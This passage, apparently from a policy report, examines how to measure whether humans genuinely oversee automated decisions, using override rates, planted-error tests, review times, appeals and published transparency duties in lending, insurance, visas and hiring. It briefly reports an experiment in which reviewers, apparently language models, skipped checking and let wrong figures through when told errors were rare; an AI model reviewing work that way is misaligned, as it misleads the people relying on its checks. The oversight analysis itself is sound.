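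AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, which describes an outside audit begun in 2021, gives the same figure. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the auditors had limited data. In a New York Times report republished as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), officials also put the figure at about 95 per cent. Officers may have kept the score at the same rate for ten years, or people may have been repeating one old measurement, and outsiders can't tell which without a dated series from the ministry.

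An override rate of 5 per cent is also hard to interpret without the system's error rate. According to Spain's interior ministry, 8 per cent of the women scored at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those scored at low risk reported being harmed again. These figures are troubling, but they don't show how many scores were mistaken, because a low risk is not zero. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had been scored at negligible or low risk. To interpret that, we would need to know what share of all the women assessed received these scores. If most did, even a good system would have given them to many of the women who were later killed.

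Override rates also depend on what the rules allow. AlgorithmWatch and The Markup describe Spanish officers raising scores by hand, so their overrides may reveal little about scores they thought too high. In Poland, job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The digital research institute HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change anyone's profile. A low override rate there would partly have reflected the rules rather than caseworkers' agreement with the profiles.

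### Planting 500 errors

Suppose the housing agency now has an official review the program's draft decision on each of its 40,000 claims a year, and the officials override 0.4 per cent of the drafts. If they change only drafts that are wrong, then:

override rate = the program's error rate × the share of errors that officials catch

Two very different offices could produce the same figure.

| | Good program, careful officials | Poor program, careless officials |
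|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 0.4 per cent, or 160 | 4 per cent, or 1,600 |
| Share that officials catch | All | One in ten |
| Overrides | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong decisions sent to claimants | 0 | 1,440 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 500 | About 500 | About 50 |

The planted-case test in the last row distinguishes them. The agency must withdraw the planted drafts before any letters go out. It can then estimate the program's own error rate by dividing the override rate by the catch rate. In the second office this is 0.4 per cent / 0.1, or 4 per cent.

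Fifty planted errors would be enough to tell these two offices apart, but 500 would give a more useful estimate. If officials catch 50 of the 500, the true catch rate is probably about 7 to 13 per cent, which implies that the program's error rate is roughly 3 to 5 per cent. Even if officials catch all 500, they could still be missing up to about 0.6 per cent of such errors, by a standard statistical rule.

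*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, recommends tracking the catch rate over time and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That test is too strict for small samples, because if a machine errs in 0.4 per cent of drafts, a perfect reviewer has about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing to correct in 100 of them.

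The calculation also assumes that officials never make a correct draft wrong. If they do, part of the 0.4 per cent consists of new mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight and recommends reading individual cases as well. The agency could have a second official examine samples of the overrides and of the drafts that officials left unchanged.

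Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, notes that they can overstate how often people detect errors. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to miss things more often when those things are rare. In the office with the good program, 500 planted errors would raise the share of wrong drafts from 0.4 to about 1.6 per cent, which might make the officials more alert than usual. An agency could reduce this problem by planting errors all year, because its officials would then always work under the conditions of the test.

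Officials' beliefs about the software also matter. *Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment in which 30 per cent of drafts were wrong. When reviewers were told the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When they were told the true rate, they always looked something up and let no wrong figure through. The reviewers were evidently language models, so the numbers may not apply to officials. But an agency that tells its staff the program is almost always right should test whether they still check its output.

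Agencies can also learn from errors that nobody planted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, what defects it had, and whether anyone found them during review or only later. A benefits agency could keep similar records of its wrong decisions. These records would include kinds of error that a test's designers had not thought of, but only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

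### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Nobody can tell how far the program influenced the official who signed Mr Brandt's refusal, because she saw its recommendation before she signed. In future cases she could write down her own judgement before seeing the recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends this, and so does *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which mentions a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

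Suppose the officials' first judgement differs from the program's in 6 per cent of claims, but they override it in only 0.4 per cent. Out of 2,400 disagreements a year, they would have deferred to the program in 2,240. They might have been right to do so, if the program is better at forecasting income. The agency could find out by comparing both forecasts with the tenants' actual earnings. Either way, it would know how often the program changed an official's mind, which the override rate does not show.

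### 1.2 seconds per claim

Time per review is often easier to obtain than a catch rate because software records it automatically. The US health insurer Cigna built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal documents obtained by the news organisation ProPublica showed that doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The Becker's Payer Issues article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* dates these figures to 2022 and quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

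At that average, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours. Cigna replied that the process lets it pay providers quickly and frees doctors for more complex reviews. A ProPublica reporter told the broadcaster OPB that the system approved some claims automatically, but that the investigation was about the denials.

Some of those claims may have needed no medical judgement, but then a doctor's signature added nothing, and patients might reasonably have thought it meant a doctor had considered their case. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so here the time alone shows there was no real review.

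Longer review times are harder to interpret. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check debt claims before a court rules against a debtor who has not responded. People using it were 26 per cent faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without it. They also made 62 per cent fewer errors about one of the required figures, the balance when the lender wrote off the debt. If a benefits agency's review times fell by a quarter, its officials might be paying less attention or using a better tool. A planted-case test would help to distinguish the two. Slow reviews are weak evidence of attention too, since an official can leave a file open without reading it.

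### Refusals that nobody appeals

The rate of reversals on appeal covers only people who appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that others may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. A high rate therefore may not show that people can still correct a system, or that the system makes many mistakes overall.

Suppose the housing agency refuses 5,600 claims in a year, 112 tenants appeal and half of them win. If the appeal decisions are right, at least 56 refusals were wrong, or 1 per cent. The other 5,488 tenants never appealed, so the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent. To narrow this range, the agency could pick 200 of the unappealed refusals at random and have different officials decide them again. If 20 were wrong, the error rate among unappealed refusals would probably lie between about 6 and 14 per cent.

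A low reversal rate can mean that appeals are useless, as with the South African grant, where applicants could not submit new evidence. In Poland, the digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon asked the government to let unemployed people appeal against their profiles. Without that right, there would be no reversal rate to record, however many profiles were wrong.

### Working without the software

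An agency may find out how much it depends on a system only when the system fails. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which people worked on fractions or reading comprehension with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. In the fractions task, they solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up more often. The trials involved short exercises rather than years of professional work, but the paper also cites a study in which doctors who regularly used AI during bowel examinations became worse at finding growths.

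Organisations can lose capacity in the same way. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and the company sharply reduced hiring. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. But service got worse, especially in unusual cases. Klarna later conceded that it had gone too far, and it started hiring again. It could recruit from a large pool of experienced people, whereas a benefits agency might find nobody outside its own office who had ever decided a housing claim.

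*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise without the machine, and that organisations measure how many planted faults they catch unaided. The housing agency could give caseworkers one day's claims, about 160, without the program's forecasts. It would record how many they finished and later compare their decisions with the tenants' actual earnings. If it repeated the exercise every year and compared the results with the first year's, it would see whether its staff had become less able to do the work without the program.

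Such measurements are still scarce, and some researchers use simulations instead. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In this model, next year's human capacity is:

*C*′ = *C* × (1 − *δD* − *α*)

Here *C* is this year's capacity, *D* is the share of decisions that people delegate, *δ* is the loss caused by delegation and *α* is the loss in years when nobody uses the capacity. Sahoo sets *δ* to 8 per cent and *α* to 9 per cent a year. In the simulations, the loss becomes irreversible after about 18 years, or 25 if people have formal ways to contest decisions.

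These periods follow from the assumed rates, which no one measured in a government that uses AI. Sahoo borrows them from research on subjects such as factory outsourcing and individual memory. One of the papers cited for the loss of skills through disuse is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Sahoo also considers values from 3 to 15 per cent for *δ* and from 2 to 15 per cent for *α*. With full delegation and no use of the remaining capacity, that capacity would halve in about two years at the highest rates and in 13 or 14 years at the lowest. The model can show how two kinds of loss might reinforce each other, but the agency's yearly exercise would be much better evidence of how fast its staff are losing skills.

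Sahoo also suggests some observable signs of decline, such as how long experts stay in their posts, which is sensible to track. The ratio of human to AI decision times is a poor measure because it rises whenever the software gets faster, even if the staff are as capable as ever. A fall in challenges to AI recommendations is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate.

### Changing or stopping a system

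People who can see that a system is failing also need to be able to change it. Polish job centres used profiling from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) recount in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the government withdrew it after a ruling by the country's Constitutional Tribunal. The profiling therefore ended about five years after it was introduced, but measuring from the first clear warning would be more informative. For Robodebt, that period was 32 months, from Terry Carney's ruling to the government's decision to stop relying solely on averaging.

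Officials who don't want to stop can cause most of a delay like this. Technical and commercial obstacles are a separate problem, which Chin and colleagues think can keep old goals in place. An organisation may spend so much on a system that works towards one goal that it is reluctant to adopt another, or it may find that the system cannot be changed.

For each requested change, the agency could record how long somebody with authority took to decide and how long the change then took to come into effect. Raising the €1,600 limit might take an afternoon. If Parliament wanted the program to minimise wrongful refusals, the agency would have to define them, collect new data and perhaps renegotiate a contract. Small changes are a poor guide to how long large ones would take, so the agency should occasionally rehearse a large one. It could also rehearse switching the program off for a week, to test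 whether the caseworkers could sustain the results they achieved on 160 claims.

### Outside the reviewers' reach

A planted-case test covers only the decisions that reach a reviewer. If officials review a tenth of the claims and catch every error in them, they still catch only about a tenth of all errors. Their catch rate would stay at 100 per cent even if the agency halved the share of claims they reviewed, so the agency needs to publish both the catch rate and the share reviewed.

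Work can also change after reviewers have approved it. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 massacre in Gwangju. Many people read the slogan, which a generative AI tool had reportedly produced, as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues recount that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process and that some signed without opening the attachments. A planted-case test would probably have exposed that habit. But someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval, so even attentive reviewers might never have seen it.

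Reviewers may also spot an error but be unable to get anyone to act on it. A commenter on the forum post about measuring disempowerment objects that testing overseers ignores their institution's incentives. Managers may fear liability if they act on a warning, or they may respond too slowly. The housing agency would therefore need to record both whether officials corrected the individual claim and what happened after they reported a fault in the program.

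The test also doesn't check whether the system's goals are right, because the agency must decide what counts as an error before it can plant one. Officials could catch all 500 planted errors while the program kept refusing tenants because of a single month's high pay, since those refusals are correct under the agency's rules. Parliament and the public should decide whether three months of pay are a fair basis for predicting a year's pay. They can do so only if they know that somebody chose that basis and they can still change it.

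## What have existing aggregate transparency duties revealed?

Laws and government policies already require some lenders, insurers, employers and public bodies to publish facts about their decisions or the software behind them. None of the duties discussed here includes a planted-case test, and most require much less than the housing agency could measure. But organisations have had to comply with them, so they are the best evidence of what an aggregate transparency duty does in practice. For each duty, it is useful to know whether it covers all decisions, shows change over time and shows the part played by people, and whether anyone has corrected anything because of it.

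Two US aggregate transparency duties can be compared directly with individual explanations, because each refusal they cover leads to a letter to the person affected and also counts towards published figures.

### Refused mortgages

A US lender that refuses a mortgage must send the applicant an *adverse-action notice*, normally within 30 days. Regulation B requires the lender to give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Lenders usually list no more than four reasons, such as too much debt for the applicant's income. Most lenders must also report the refusal in their annual data under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA). For each application, the lender records the outcome, the applicant's race, sex and income, details of the loan, and the reasons for any refusal.

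HMDA therefore pools, by law, the kind of information found in individual refusal letters. Unlike the EU's content moderation database, it also includes favourable decisions, so anyone can calculate a refusal rate. People once had to request each lender's records from the lender, but can now download them, according to the CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*.

Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, used the public data to study more than 30 million mortgage applications for home purchases between 2018 and 2024. The refusal rate rose from 12.2 to 15.7 per cent when interest rates climbed in 2022 and 2023, because loan payments took up more of applicants' incomes. A lender could truthfully have told an applicant refused in 2023 that her debts were too high for her income, but she would not have learned from this that a loan of the same size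 might have been approved two years earlier.

The data also revealed a rule of thumb that lenders did not have to mention in their letters. The refusal rate jumps by 15 to 17 percentage points where a borrower's debt payments reach 50 per cent of income. It does not jump at 43 per cent, the level below which lenders get extra legal protection.

The best-known findings concern race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that lenders refused about 18 per cent of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. When Garcia and Garriga adjusted for the lender and for applicants' recorded finances, Black applicants were still 7.8 percentage points more likely to be refused. But the public file omits credit scores, largely to protect privacy, so researchers cannot use it alone to settle what causes the gap.

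Bhutta and colleagues had access to the confidential version, which includes credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. These programs, used by government-backed mortgage schemes, assess applications without using race. After accounting for this information, the researchers found an unexplained gap of about 2 points for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

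Part of that remainder may come from facts that even the confidential data omit, such as savings. To test this, the researchers ranked lenders by strictness, meaning how often they refused white applicants with a given risk. Stricter lenders had larger racial gaps, and the least strict had almost none. Strict lenders' loans also performed better than the recorded risks predicted, which suggests these lenders were reacting to real financial differences. The test is indirect, since some strict lenders could also be prejudiced. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, also had data on creditworthiness and found that racial gaps in approvals and prices shrank after adjustment but remained "economically meaningful".

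The estimates of 7.8 and 2 points come from different years and methods, so credit scores may not explain the whole difference. But people's conclusions about discrimination still depend heavily on which columns the government releases. The public can currently see the more alarming figure but little of the evidence needed to interpret it.

The confidential data also come closest to showing people's role in lending decisions. They include both the software's recommendation and the lender's final decision, so a regulator could calculate how often each lender departs from the recommendation. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often apply stricter standards than the software does. Some departures may come from a lender's own software rather than a loan officer's judgement, so that rate would be only a rough measure of how often people override the software. The public file names the underwriting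 system but omits its recommendation.

Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, analysed over 37 million applications and found that Black borrowers were 41 per cent more likely than white borrowers to have an incomplete one. Consistent with this, Bhutta and colleagues found that when finances did not explain a minority applicant's refusal, lenders often reported that the application was incomplete or that they could not verify information. They suggest that loan officers may give some applicants less help. A letter telling an applicant that her payslip was missing would look innocuous on its own, because it would not show whether the loan officer had chased other applicants for theirs.

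HMDA has probably helped narrow the unexplained racial gap in lending. A study of lending in the early 1990s by Alicia Munnell and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants, several times the recent estimate. Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair-lending law, which regulators check partly by using HMDA data. But automated underwriting spread over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from publishing figures.

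Published figures also need a law that gives them consequences. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing Regulation B so that a lender would no longer break the rules by unintentionally disadvantaging a group. The statistics that reveal such discrimination would still be published under HMDA, but they would support fewer legal claims.

### Refused treatments

US health insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called *prior authorization*. A 2024 federal rule covers most of the insurance programmes overseen by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). It requires insurers to give specific reasons for denials and to publish metrics (CMS, 2026). Insurers had to post their first figures, for 2025, by 31 March 2026.

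In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the health policy research organisation KFF collected the results from 14 large insurers with about 71 million members. The first column below covers private plans for people on Medicare, who are mostly over 65, the second covers private plans for people on Medicaid, and the third covers plans that people buy through the federal insurance marketplace.

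| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12 per cent | 14 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Urgent requests denied | 10 per cent | 12 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Appealed standard denials that were overturned | 67 per cent | 47 per cent | 43 per cent |

The last row is the most useful to a patient who has received a denial letter. Few people appeal, and a patient who reads why the insurer refused a scan does not learn that many appeals succeed. Success rates also vary by insurer. In Medicare Advantage, Centene overturned more than 90 per cent of appealed denials, and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40 per cent. Some of these patients may have won by supplying a missing document, so the figures don't show how many of the original denials were mistakes.

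Denial rates are harder to use, because insurers need only publish percentages. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One requires approval for 1,000 treatments and refuses 50. The other requires it for only the 250 most doubtful treatments and also refuses 50. Their denial rates are 5 and 20 per cent, although they refuse the same number of treatments and the first causes far more paperwork. Similarly, KFF had found in earlier Medicare Advantage data that insurers that required more approvals denied a smaller share of requests. Percentages also obscure the results of appeals, since an insurer that reports overturning 0 per cent of denials might have rejected every appeal or received none.

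The figures were also hard to find. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* reports that insurers posted them in inconsistent places, sometimes across several pages. KFF could not find the marketplace figures for CVS, which had about 5 per cent of that market. Some insurers gave only a national average, although people buy these plans in a particular state.

The rule requires insurers to publish how long patients wait for an answer, but not what their staff do in that time, such as how long a doctor spends on the file. The median wait was about a day for standard requests. An insurer whose doctors rejected claims in bulk, as Cigna's did, could still report a median wait of one day. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such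 as AI. That would be a start, but it would not show whether anybody read the file.

Massachusetts provides the clearest case of a correction. In 2025 the state ordered insurers in its private market to report how many prior authorization requests they received for each type of service. KFF reports that some services had many requests and a high approval rate, so patients were waiting for permission they nearly always got. After publishing its analysis in 2026, the state banned prior authorization for many services, including radiology for cancer patients and physical therapy. The federal figures could not have led to this reform, because they combine all services into one percentage.

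CMS has begun to fix some of the gaps. In its July 2026 instructions, it said that a page isn't public if people can't reach it by ordinary navigation, and that it "expects" insurers to give the underlying counts. In April, CMS (2026) had proposed requiring those counts, along with figures for drugs and for requests that remain denied after appeal, but still not a breakdown by service. For Medicare Advantage, the government plans to require more detailed reports from the 2027 plan year, after a voluntary pilot.

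In June 2025, dozens of insurers also pledged to improve prior authorization. A year later, Sausser and Rayasam (2026) reported in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that some of them had not signed an update to the pledge. If insurers keep reporting comparable figures, patients can check whether the companies that signed improved more than those that didn't.

### Registers of government software

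Most governments that publish anything about their algorithms publish a register. Unlike mortgage and insurance figures, which describe decisions, a register describes systems. A typical entry gives the system's purpose, the data it uses, the office responsible and the role of staff.

The first problem is that registers omit many systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in use or development across central government. Only 5 per cent of them were in the national algorithm register, though registration was not then compulsory. The United Kingdom made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. By January 2025 the government had published 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. Canada opened a federal AI register in November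 2025 with just over 400 systems from 42 institutions.

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses every year. The December 2024 edition listed more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from better reporting rather than wider use of AI. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies in 2023, it found complete information in only five. The White House has also changed the definitions and reporting instructions between editions. An annual inventory can therefore be up to date and still be a poor guide to change. Uber's files had a similar problem after one field changed its meaning. The Dutch and British registers rely more on officials to revise an entry when a system changes, so a reader can't assume that an old entry still describes the software in use.

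Even a complete and current register would reveal little about how systems behave. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. They chose Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises the caseworkers who decide. Its fairly detailed entry covers the datasets, the laws that Avola applies, the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure, and records that the city has assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

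The researchers asked eight people from the city government, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices to map how Avola fits into the wider organisation. They then applied a method from industrial safety engineering, which treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts draw each controller, such as a caseworker or manager, with the instructions they give to the process below and the feedback they get from it, then look for places where an instruction could be wrong or feedback could be missing. For example, a caseworker who never hears which refusals an appeal body reversed lacks the feedback to correct later decisions.

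The participants identified hazards that de Troya and colleagues say nobody could have seen from the register alone. These included wrongly denying people benefits, a gradual decline in the system's performance, and people's inability to contest a wrong decision. This was a small exercise on one tool, and it identified possible problems rather than ones that had occurred. But a public worried about gradual change most needs to notice a decline in performance, and the register entry did not reveal that risk, even though it described the software, the law and the staff.

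Registers may do more good inside government. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research describing them as a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because officials filling in an entry must find out which systems they run and whether anyone has assessed the risks. Rotterdam's auditors, however, concluded that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. The auditors and some researchers would aim registers at watchdogs and oversight bodies, which have more time and expertise than most residents and could make better use of technical detail that an ordinary claimant would find useless.

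### Canada's visa triage

Canada requires more of its departments than a register entry. Before using an automated decision system, a department must complete an *algorithmic impact assessment*, a questionnaire that scores the system's risk from level I to level IV, and publish the result. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the assessment of one system with what visa applicants wrote on Reddit about their experiences.

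The system sorts applications for temporary visas by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility of some applicants, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer screens every applicant for security and similar concerns and makes the final decision without seeing the system's rules or analysis. Withholding these is a sensible way to stop officers copying a machine's recommendation, and the assessment explains it clearly.

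The assessment explains much less about how the system works in practice. Only nine of its 65 risk questions call for a long answer. It mentions bias tests, change logs and override records, but repeatedly notes that these are not public. It gives little detail about what makes an application "complex" or how the sorting affects the outcome. Outsiders can therefore learn that the department tracks human intervention, but not how often officers intervene.

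Change over time is also hard to see. The National Research Council, which reviewed the system, endorsed retraining the models every three months. The department would then use about four versions a year, and one description could be accurate for all of them even if their results differed. The reviewers also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. That choice helps the officials who maintain the system more than the applicants, who never see the trees.

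On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria from each other's refusals. According to one post, a traveller who had declared C$1,500 for a stop of about four hours in Canada between flights was refused on the grounds that his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his trip. Others asked whether their nationality or a US visa would affect their chances, or compared waiting times because the official estimate had grown from around 210 days to more than 390. The assessment discusses testing for bias by gender but has little on nationality. It also rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", although one applicant wanted her parents with her when her baby was born.

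This evidence is limited because only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts collected belonged to the groups the researchers analysed closely, and people with a refusal or a long wait have more reason to post. An officer also made each refusal, so the posts can't show that the triage system caused any of them. But they do show that a published assessment and a letter with reasons can both leave basic questions unanswered. Das and colleagues argue that outsiders still can't verify the claims about fairness, and the department could change that by publishing the test results it already has. Refusal rates and waiting times by nationality and level of complexity would answer many of the applicants' questions.

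### Audits of hiring software in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias at least once a year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares groups using an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

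Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The share of employers covered by the law that published an audit could be anywhere from under 5 per cent, if all 391 used such a tool, to 100 per cent, if only those 18 did.

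An employer can thus avoid the duty by concluding that its recruiters make the real decisions, which nobody outside can check. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar problem. The audits can't show whether the employer is right, because they measure whom the tool selects and not what recruiters do with its selections. A bad ratio also gives an employer a reason to decide that the law does not apply, so the audits that employers do publish are likely to be the more flattering ones.

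The city has done little to find the missing audits. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints, which candidates are unlikely to make about a tool they haven't been told about, and had received only two in about two years.

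Several employers can also rely on one audit that combines their data, so a published ratio might reflect a supplier's customers in general rather than the particular employer's applicants. As in the pymetrics data, a reassuring average could hide large disparities. Local Law 144 itself does not require an employer to change a tool that performs badly, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

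### The EU database

The AI Act provides for a central EU database of high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* lists what it will contain. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must enter the system's purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, the instructions for use, and whether the system is still on the market or in service. A public authority that uses the system adds its contact details and summaries of its assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

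Entries have no field for how many people the housing agency refused, how often its program was wrong, or how many recommendations officials changed. They must be kept up to date, but they also have no field for each version's results, so a reader can't use them to compare this year with last. A summary of the rights assessment might describe how staff supervise the software, but it would describe what the agency intends, as the entry for Avola does.

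Under Article 49, reproduced by Springlex (2024), high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, providers leave out the description of the operating logic. A European version of Canada's visa triage would probably belong in this section, so the public would learn less about it than Canadians can learn from their government's questionnaire.

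The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened the entries for another group of systems. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk, even though its use appears in Annex III, if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register the system and name the exemption it relies on, but the entry no longer includes a short summary of the provider's grounds or the list of countries where the system is available. The regulation's preamble justifies this as a way to cut costs, and national authorities can still ask to see the full assessment.

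That saving seems small compared with the loss. The deleted summary was one of the few places in the database where a company had to justify a decision to the public, and that decision was whether most of the safeguards should apply. The final text is still better for outsiders than the Commission's original proposal, which would have ended registration of these systems. Ms Lind's agency could not use the exemption in any case, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

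It is unclear when the agency would have to register. The regulation did not postpone Article 49, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the agency could raise the same objections as with Article 86, because the rule that classifies its software as high-risk is postponed and software already in use gets extra time. According to the regulation's preamble, this extra time covers a whole type and model, so if one agency had the housing program in service before December 2027, another could install an identical copy in 2028 and get the same delay.

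### The duties compared

The best evidence that transparency duties can lead to corrections comes from mortgage lending and Massachusetts. In both cases, an authority had records detailed enough to locate a problem and the power to act on it. The federal insurance figures are too new to judge by the same standard.

| Duty | Does it cover all decisions? | Does it show change over time? | Does it show the part played by people? | Has it led to a correction? |
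|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage data | Nearly all applications to most lenders | Yes, every year | Partly, in confidential data | Probably, together with enforcement |
| US prior-authorization figures | All requests to the insurers covered, except for drugs, but only as percentages | Not yet, apart from older Medicare Advantage data | No | No clear federal case yet; Massachusetts acted on its own, more detailed data |
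| Government registers and inventories | No, they list systems, and many are missing | Poorly, because updates are uneven and definitions change | They describe the intended role of staff | Mostly better record-keeping inside government |
| Canada's impact assessments | No, they describe each system's design and risks | Not in the visa case | They describe officers' role, but the visa system's override records are not public | No clear case in the visa study |
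| New York's hiring audits | Only for tools that employers accept are covered | In principle, through yearly audits | No | No clear case, and enforcement has been weak |
| EU high-risk database | No, it will list systems, some of them in secret | Only whether a system is still in use | Perhaps, in summaries of assessments | Too early to tell |

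## How should individual rights and aggregate duties be combined?

Lawyers argued about whether individual rights make benefit agencies accurate long before those agencies had software to decide claims. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before the state stopped their payments, and similar rights soon spread to other programmes. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) traces these rights to the premise that agencies would decide more accurately if people had procedural rights like those in court.

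The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw challenged that premise in 1974, in *The Management Side of Due Process*. A hearing can correct a decision only for someone who asks for one, so even perfect hearings would not change a refusal that nobody appeals. Mashaw concluded that due process should include quality control, which would require an agency to look for errors in all its decisions and deal with their causes.

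The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, had already recommended this to federal agencies in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973). It wanted statistics on the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of claims processing, broken down by type of case, stage and office, so that managers could see where mistakes arose. It also wanted agencies to find out whether claimants' money, social status or access to a representative affected their results.

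### How much quality control?

In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw (1980) considered how much an agency should spend on checking decisions. An average US disability claim was then worth about $30,000, and the government spent less than $500 deciding it. If avoiding an error saved the full $30,000, getting one more decision in a hundred right would be worth $300 per claim and would justify spending 60 per cent more.

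Mashaw thought this calculation was too simple, because a wrongful refusal leaves the money with taxpayers instead of destroying it. The harm depends on how much the claimant needed the money. Refusing a severely disabled person is therefore a much worse error than misjudging a borderline case. Errors in borderline cases are also harder to identify. An agency that counts every error equally could improve its error rate by concentrating on cases where little is at stake.

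The best test of quality control had discouraging results. In 1998 the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, set up a team of experienced lawyers to check a random 5 per cent of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge before the decision went out. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare checked decisions with unchecked ones. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often courts reversed the board.

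For over a decade, the board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), it reached this figure by counting errors very leniently. When the team found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed further, the case still came back to the board nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so this rate can't be applied to all the board's decisions. The comparison between randomly checked and unchecked cases doesn't have this weakness.

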